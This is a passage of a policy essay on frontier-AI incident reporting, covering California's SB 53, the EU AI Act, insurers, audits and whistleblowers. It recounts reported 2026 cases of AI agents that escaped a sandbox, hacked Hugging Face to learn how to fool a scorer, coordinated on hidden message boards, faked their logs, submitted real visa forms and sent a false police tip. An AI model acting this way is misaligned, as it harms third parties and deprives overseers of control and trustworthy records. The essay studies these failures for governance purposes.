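Supporters of liability and insurance therefore need companies to report much of what a regulator would want to know. They disagree with supporters of mandatory reporting about who should receive the information and who should use it to set standards.

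| Approach | Who receives the information | Who writes the detailed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | The regulator | The regulator |
| Mutual insurer | The insurer, and members who review incidents | The insurer, which the developers own |
| Disclosure to markets | Insurers, auditors, investors and buyers | Each sets its own terms |
| Industry body like FINRA | The industry body and its government supervisor | The industry body, with government approval |

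A mutual insurer could get franker reports than a regulator, since it would have no power to prosecute and could borrow engineers from its members. But its members are competitors, and a developer that won't show METR's unredacted findings to a parliamentary committee may be just as reluctant to show its rivals how an incident happened. The government would also stay uninformed unless the mutual had to pass on what it learned.

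American terrorism insurance provides a precedent for insurers passing information to the government. Each year the Treasury gives insurers a hypothetical attack and asks them to estimate their losses. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* reports that all but the smallest insurers have had to respond since 2017, that at least 90% do, and that the Treasury sees only combined, anonymous results. Combined figures for AI would show officials how large a loss insurers expect, but a regulator that wanted to limit access to model weights would still need information from each developer.

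Letting the mutual write the standard is riskier than letting it collect the reports. Courts usually judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry could therefore reduce its payouts by keeping the industry's standards low, as Trout recognises. Strict liability would remove that incentive, because members would have to pay for the harm even if their practices were common. As long as negligence remains the usual rule, the government should set at least the minimum standard itself.

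## Do reporting duties cover the incidents and systems that matter?

Regulators, insurers and industry bodies can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. California's reporting law, SB 53, had been in force for six months when AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems in July 2026. State officials later concluded that OpenAI had not been required to tell them about the break-in.

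### The Hugging Face break-in

According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure how well they could hack. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might store the answers to their test.

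Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion in which it counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a California Assembly hearing. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that Hugging Face alerted the authorities before it knew whose agents were responsible.

Hugging Face told the public on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They ran on at least two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, launched that month, and a more capable unreleased model.

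OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, investigate within limits it set. Their report came out in late August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a message board agents were using to communicate, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

The first outsider to notice was therefore the victim. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own network, no outside victim could have raised the alarm.

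### Why California was owed no report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the state did not mean SB 53 to cover all cyber incidents at AI companies. The California law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and a company must report any of them.

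| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury | The agents were looking for test answers, and they injured nobody |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The damage was far below the law's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
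| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but they injured nobody |
| A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined each part of the deception clause soon after the break-in. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs make deception much easier to establish, but the investigators published their finding about the logs after Snow testified.

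KQED interprets the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's interpretation fits the wording better, because the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment.

They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy, because an attack with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass harm. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that escape their developer's control. The agents had carried out such an attack and escaped control, though on a much smaller scale than the definition requires. Snow's answer was defensible in August, but the investigators' findings have weakened it.

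A company has to report under this clause only if all three elements are met. If its lawyers think the elements are independent and each is 60% likely to be met, they would put the chance that the law requires a report at about 22%. Arnold and Llerena also object that a company or the state often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone before an investigation, which the report is supposed to start.

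The California Assembly's background paper described the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The paper left out the deception clause, the only one that might have applied.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no AI breakout had clearly met that definition.

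### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, although it may not have been required to. The AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. None of these clearly describes the break-in. The Commission's guidelines also include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines aren't binding. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, even those involving a model that the company never releases.

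Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption works when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. Commission officials think the exemption stops applying once an agent has effects outside the lab, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). That seems the better view, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an escaped agent is operating in those conditions.

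OpenAI's report did not satisfy the AI Office, which asked for more information. Faisal says the Commission could open a formal case in December or January. If it does, the outcome may settle how far the Act covers testing.

The AI Office learned about other incidents less directly. In September, independent security researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report.

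Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv says OpenAI did not. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when.

The EU's vague definition led to at least one report, while California's narrower one led to none. OpenAI couldn't be sure it was exempt, and the AI Office was about to gain the power to impose large fines. The Commission had also made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But a vague definition also lets a company decide that an incident isn't serious. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, because it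 reported the gravest known incident but not the one at RubyGems.

Other governments depended on the companies to disclose incidents voluntarily. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. In the United States, no federal law clearly required OpenAI to report any of these incidents. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records after the Hugging Face break-in but, according to Mission Local, received little.

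### Anthropic's tests and the visa forms

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Faisal reports that the company found three runs in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Anthropic had misunderstood its testing partner's arrangements, and the models had internet access when they were supposed to be isolated. The company stopped all such tests on 23 July, told the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

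SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report these intrusions to California. They injured nobody, and the deception clause fits them less well than it fits the Hugging Face break-in, because the models didn't have to get past a control to reach the internet. Whether they were serious incidents under EU law depends on the same disputed definition.

In the visa case, a practice copy of a government form failed to load, so an Anthropic model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that the model filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported this to the government, though no American law clearly required it to. The case also doesn't appear to meet the EU's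 definition of a reportable incident.

| Incident | Did SB 53 require a report? | Did the EU's AI Act? | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | State officials say no; the deception clause is arguable | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| RubyGems | Probably not | Disputed; OpenAI filed no formal report | Independent researchers |
| German wiki | No | Disputed; accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported it | Journalists |
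| Anthropic's test intrusions | No | Disputed | Anthropic |
| Visa applications | No | Probably not | Anthropic |

A broader definition would not solve the problem of late discovery. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. SB 53 gives companies 15 days from discovery to report an incident, so even if the law had covered the tip, Anthropic could have reported it more than two months after the event and still met the deadline.

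### Rules that need the facts they are meant to produce

Kwon and Casper explain why regulators struggle to find out about models that a company uses only internally. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers an activity before it demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. With an internal model, it may be unable to establish this, because it needs to know how much computing went into the model, what the model can do and how the company uses it. It can't demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

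Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. It would let the Energy Department request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would have to know which developers to ask. The bill's ban on deployment would apply only once a model left the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper think a company could run a powerful internal model for years, in breach of the bill, without the government finding out.

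New York's register will solve part of this problem by listing the large developers for officials, but it won't include the models those developers run. California and New York also require companies to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word.

For the best-known companies, the problem is narrower than Kwon and Casper's argument may imply. California knew that OpenAI was a frontier developer, but not that it was running an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. The AI Office could question OpenAI in detail because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. The argument would apply fully to a start-up that trains a powerful model in secret, with no customers and no known victims.

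Kwon and Casper suggest that reporting duties could depend on what a model does instead of what the company calls it. A law might cover any model that does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's hacking test would have met the last condition. But regulators would depend on companies to tell them when a model met one of these conditions.

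A law could instead impose the duties once the total computing a model uses in operation passes a threshold. Companies would find this harder to evade, but the threshold could cover a harmless model that does a lot of routine work and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

### Failures and ordinary work

Kwon and Casper also distinguish reports of failures from reports of ordinary operations. An incident report describes what went wrong in one case, but not how often the company runs similar tests, how many agents can reach the internet or who monitors them. Without that information, officials can't tell whether the incident was a rare event or a sign of routine carelessness.

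Anthropic's review is useful partly because it included the total number of runs. Three intrusions in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. Three in 300 would be one in 100 and would suggest a very different company, but the three incident reports might look the same. A company that reports no incidents also needs to report how many runs it checked. If it checked 1,000 runs and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 330, at the 95% confidence level. If it checked 141,006, the upper limit is about one in 47,000.

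Governments would want to know about some developments that aren't incidents. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold, which meant that it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI paused some internal work on the model, although nothing had gone wrong.

Of the reports required by state laws, California's confidential summaries of risks from internal use come closest to covering ordinary operations, but the company keeps the underlying test data. Officials would learn more from a short, standard set of numbers, such as how many tests ran with safeguards switched off and how many of those had any route to the internet.

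### Proposals to widen the duties

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the AI governance think tank in September, makes seven recommendations:

- require companies to report near misses;
- cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
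- make it easier to trace an agent to the company responsible for it;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports;
- require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Under the first two recommendations, the law would cover most of the 2026 incidents. The recommendation on tracing agents addresses a weakness, since Hugging Face had to announce the attack without knowing where it came from. Preserving data matters more when agents can fake their own logs.

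Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the events most likely to change how governments and the public understand the risks. These include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. They would let an agency adjust the list, because an event that is surprising this year may be familiar by next year. They also want officials to be able to investigate after a report. California would not have learned from its brief form how hard the sandbox was to escape or how long OpenAI took to notice.

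Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, three weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) says developers would have seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours. If the bill had been in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in by 28 July, and perhaps Astra's new abilities too. Much would depend on which models the department decided to cover and what thresholds it set in consultation with developers and other experts.

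OpenAI now supports a broader law in California. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company opposed SB 53 before its own models escaped. This change of position weakens the argument that large developers couldn't cope with wider reporting duties, although a rule that suits OpenAI may burden a smaller competitor.

### Too many reports

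The main argument against broad duties is that officials would receive more trivial reports than they could handle. The Next Web reported in July that the EU unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people. If ten developers each reported 20 near misses a week, and an official needed a day to examine each one, the reports would take 200 working days a week. The whole unit has only 180, even if it does nothing else.

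Officials would have much less work if they examined only the worst cases closely. If they spent five minutes on each report and a full day on one in 20, the same 200 reports would take about 12 working days. Arnold and Llerena recommend a similar system, with brief notices for a wide range of events, fuller reports for a narrower range, and periodic reports for matters that aren't urgent. Companies could also combine minor events into a single anonymous report. But an official who spends only five minutes on a report may overlook the early sign of a serious problem, as OpenAI may have done when it detected irregular activity in May.

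The choice of definition would also affect the number of reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts events that caused real-world harm and near misses that could have. Hoefer describes a different test, from voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October 2026. Under that guidance, an agent causes a "control incident" if it takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits set by its operator, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

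The federal test seems a better basis for a mandatory duty. It would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably the visa applications, and officials wouldn't have to prove deception or wait for someone to get hurt. The word "significant" should exclude most of the odd actions that a company's filters block every day, though an agency would have to publish examples so that companies apply it consistently.

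A broad duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic had three intrusions to disclose because it searched its records, and a competitor that never searched would have had nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting problems by testing less. The same reasoning supports a minimum requirement to review logs.

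### What the counts could settle

California's emergency office must send its first annual report on critical safety incidents to the legislature and governor in 2027. The report must leave out trade secrets and sensitive security information, but a count of incidents would reveal neither. Faisal reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge, cited more than 20 documented loss-of-control incidents at frontier developers in 2026. If California's count for the year is zero or one, that would be strong evidence that the state's definition misses most of the incidents that matter. If the count is much higher, companies have been reporting incidents that the public never heard about, and SB 53 works better than it appears to.

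Counts would be more useful still if governments published them under a common, broader definition and compared them with what outsiders had found. Suppose companies report 12 incidents, researchers, victims and journalists independently discover 10, and four incidents are on both lists. Companies have then reported 40% of the incidents that outsiders found. If they also reported 40% of all incidents, the total would be 30. The two lists together contain 18 incidents, so about 12 would be on neither list. The true number would probably be higher, because companies are more likely to report incidents that they expect outsiders to discover anyway.

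## Are companies' own reports complete and accurate?

A company may leave an incident out of its reports because it wants to hide it or because it never found it. Penalties can deter companies from hiding incidents, but they help much less with incidents that nobody in the company has noticed.

### When silence gives a company away

Economic theory gives a reason to expect companies to disclose a lot even when no law requires it. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who can withhold what they know about a product but can't lie about it. If buyers know that a seller has the information, they treat silence as bad news, and almost every seller ends up disclosing, a result economists call unravelling.

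Suppose five developers have safety scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and investors value each developer at its score. If all five stay silent, investors assume the average, 60, so the developers with 100 and 80 gain by publishing. The average of the other three is 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. Investors can then work out that the last developer has 20.

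Some companies stay silent if disclosure is expensive. Suppose that publishing costs each company 25, because rivals learn something from it. The developers worth 100 and 80 still publish. The developer worth 60 would be left with 35 if it published, while investors value the silent companies at 40, so it stays silent, as do the two below it.

The chain also breaks if outsiders don't know what there is to disclose. Suppose that publishing is free and there are ten developers, two at each score, but only one of each pair has run the test that reveals the score, and outsiders can't tell which. The tested developers that scored 100, 80 and 60 publish. Those that scored 40 and 20 stay silent, as do the five untested developers, whose average is 60. The silent group averages about 51, so outsiders treat a developer that knows it scored 20 as if it had scored about 51.

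Disclosure by frontier AI developers can help their competitors, and outsiders seldom know which tests a developer has run on a model it uses only in-house. A regulator could reduce the second problem with little effort by requiring companies to list every safety test they ran, even if the results stay confidential. Officials could then see which results are missing from a company's report and ask for them.

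### When honesty pays

Companies can also lie. A company that cares only about money reports honestly when *pF* > *G*, where *p* is the chance that someone detects a false report, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the company gains by concealment.

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If a violation has a 10% chance of being detected, the expected fine is $100,000, which is less than two hours of revenue for a company just above the law's threshold of $500 million a year. Suppose that admitting a flaw would delay a release and cost that company $5 million, or 1% of its annual revenue. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it from hiding the flaw even if detection were certain. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter it.

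For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fines look like this:

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 10% detection | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $100,000 | 5 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | 16 minutes |
| EU | $300 million (3% of turnover) | $30 million | 26 hours |

The 10% chance of detection is an assumption, and the true figure may be higher. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. It examines former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002, because those companies then faced unusually close scrutiny. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the expected fine in California would still be only about $333,000. A missing test result may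 also be harder to discover than missing money, which usually leaves a gap in somebody's accounts.

Companies have more to lose than the fine. California could count several false statements as separate violations, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. A scandal that took 1% off a company worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, would cost its owners $17.5 billion. The risk of such a loss is a much stronger reason to be honest about facts that would alarm investors than anything in SB 53, though that incentive is weaker when the danger is to people with no stake in the company.

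SB 53 also excuses false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is fair to companies that make honest mistakes, but it gives companies little reason to look for problems.

### What outsiders found in Anthropic's reports

Readers who see both the private and public versions of a company's report can tell what the company knew but chose not to publish. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues read both versions of the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with misaligned models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models had limited abilities. But examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

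A member of the public who read only the published version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence they read was true. The comparison can't reveal anything missing from both versions, because the reviewers worked only from the company's document.

Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A prosecutor would struggle to show that the public statement was false, since 1.97 is less than two.

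Other reviews found fewer problems, or different ones. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the evidence was generally clearly represented. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. That claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to an updated METR review (2026), and METR's own research had found that people give poorly calibrated estimates in such surveys. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could disagree.

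Companies have left some problems out of their reports because they did not know about them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous requests. Anthropic then concluded that past chemical and biological risk had been higher than it had thought. It could not have reported the gap before finding it, even if a law had required it to.

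Anthropic's July disclosure of three break-ins by its models was also incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts to show METR, the company found a batch that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

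The search was far larger than any regulator could have made. But a method that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four known ones about one time in 16, and these four were alike because they came from tests built by the same partner. Anthropic discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police only later in September. The company may have considered the tip less serious, or the search may not have covered it. The fourth break-in is encouraging in one respect, because preparing records for an outsider led the company to a mistake that its own search had missed.

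### Eighteen days at OpenAI

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in saw much more than a company's own report, but within limits that OpenAI helped to set. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

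According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. A company that believed the first explanation might only hide the answers better, and its agents would still have a reason to attack whoever held information about the scorer.

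OpenAI confined the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, and what the agents did and why. One of the questions was included at OpenAI's request. They agreed to leave out how well the company's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI had investigated properly and planned the right repairs.

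None of the seven questions was about who approved the tests or what managers did about the warning signs in May. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the report was good but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

The findings depended on access to data as well as the choice of questions. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, they got 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. They substantially expanded and revised their findings over the return visits. The original plan was for a single two-day visit.

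They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the material. They noticed no lies in its work but weren't confident that they would have caught one. Their report is strong evidence about what the agents did during those 18 days, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI had been careful.

### Transparency scores and broken promises

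Researchers comparing many companies usually have to work from public documents. The best-known comparison is the Foundation Model Transparency Index by Wan and colleagues. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of companies in the 2025 edition, scoring around 75, 35 and 15 out of 100.

That spread in scores is hard to reconcile with unravelling, because the companies near 15 would have published more if silence did them serious harm. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, since industry-wide incentives seem to have little effect. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, though Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had also made the criteria for several indicators stricter.

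The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are true. A company could raise its score by publishing a detailed but misleading account of its training data.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, used a detailed scoring guide to rate the public conduct of 16 companies against eight commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little above half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

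A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that met their criteria. The company may still guard its weights, and one with excellent security might have good reasons to publish little about it. The study can show that the public has no way to confirm a promise, but showing that a company broke the promise would require access to the company.

The commitments in that study were also voluntary, whereas SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their frameworks. No comparable study has yet measured whether they do. At a hearing in August, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

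### What Boeing left out

The Boeing 737 MAX is one of the best-documented cases of a company giving its regulator incomplete safety information. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Boeing originally told the FAA that MCAS would act only in unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and could move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training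 pilots needed said they didn't. The training officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep training requirements low. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the new model. Southwest's first order was for 150 planes, so $150 million was at stake. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have had to exceed $1.5 billion for full disclosure to be the cheaper choice.

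The FAA also relied on Boeing employees to check Boeing's work. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's staff to approve parts of a design on its behalf, while the manufacturer still pays and manages them. The final report of the House transportation committee (2020) describes a simulator session in 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. At least four of the authorised employees knew about the session, and none told the FAA.

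In 2013, another of them agreed with a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because a new function might require more certification work and training. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Through this arrangement, the FAA had people inside the company with the information it needed, but their careers depended on Boeing.

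In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including their assumptions about pilots' reactions. They can face penalties for knowingly leaving it out. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the law protects them from interference. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Only $243.6 million of that was a criminal fine, and most of the rest compensated airlines. Prosecutors also charged Boeing's former chief technical pilot with deceiving the FAA, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

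The comparison with Boeing probably makes AI reporting look easier than it is. The FAA had decades of experience and detailed standards, so investigators could say exactly which documents should have been updated. They also had two crashes to explain and the power to obtain Boeing's emails. If an AI developer leaves something out of a report and no disaster follows, nobody may have a reason to look for the omission.

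### Employees who speak up

Employees often know what is missing from a report. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the federal regulator of financial markets, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). But 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities.

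Employees seem more likely to reveal fraud when they can be paid for it. In health care, where a whistleblower can receive a share of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. California's AI law offers no such reward. The maximum fine is $1 million, so if the state paid 30% of it, the top rate in the federal programme for financial whistleblowers, an engineer would receive $300,000, perhaps less than a year's pay. An employee with a large shareholding could lose more than that if the disclosure hurt the company's share price.

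Companies can also discourage people from talking after they leave. In 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms.

Legal protection for whistleblowers takes few resources and is worth having, and California should extend it to all of a developer's employees. But a regulator can't count on hearing from whistleblowers. If no one comes forward, the company may be honest, its staff may be afraid, or the few people who know may not realise that the official report differs from what they know.

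### Auditors and records

The accuracy of an audit depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

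METR, AI's leading outside assessor, takes no payment from companies for its assessments, but it needs their permission for access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its process, its redactions and how it worded some unflattering claims. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

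METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. Still, the Gujarat auditors became more honest when someone other than the companies they audited assigned, paid and checked them, and a legal right of access would give AI auditors a similar freedom. But pollution is easier to recheck than most of what an AI auditor has to judge. A second auditor can recount the people with access to model weights, but may reasonably disagree with the first about whether a safety committee has real authority.

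Auditors and investigators also need records. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing, and Boeing could not find any documents for its staff's earlier work removing and replacing the panel. AI companies can store far more detailed records than an aircraft factory, but their own models may interfere with those records. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts that agents had made the log show one command while running another. The faked entries they found were small experiments and easy to spot. A rule on preserving records should therefore require companies to keep a copy that the agents can't reach from the start of each test, since nobody knows in advance which test will go wrong.

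### A record to hold a company to

Even an incomplete report can be useful, because it commits the company to a version of events. thezvi learned about unmonitored agents and questionable training methods from Anthropic's partly redacted report on itself. METR could criticise Anthropic's February argument because the company had set it out. By the time METR finished its updated review, it expected Anthropic to change the report.

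A written statement also makes later concealment riskier. Investigators could compare Boeing's early description of MCAS with the plane it built. Without that description, Boeing could have said it had never told the FAA anything different.

This defence of imperfect reports works only if their statements are specific enough to be proved wrong. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic can change its safety policy at any time, so readers mostly have to trust it. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists claims, for example that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment "is likely to be mitigated". It is hard to think of an event short of a catastrophe that would prove this false, and even a catastrophe might just have been bad luck. By contrast, Anthropic's belief that its test models had no internet access was easy to disprove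 once somebody searched the transcripts. Likewise, if a company reports that 30 people could copy its model weights on 1 March, an auditor, employee or prosecutor can check that number against the day's access list.

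## Can governments turn reports into precise rules?

Even if every company truthfully reported how many people could copy its model weights, governments would still have to decide how many is too many. The plan to collect reports first and write precise rules later depends on regulators being able to turn reports into limits like this. Regulators of cars, nuclear plants and chemicals have been trying to do this for years or decades, with mixed results.

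### Crash reports from automated cars

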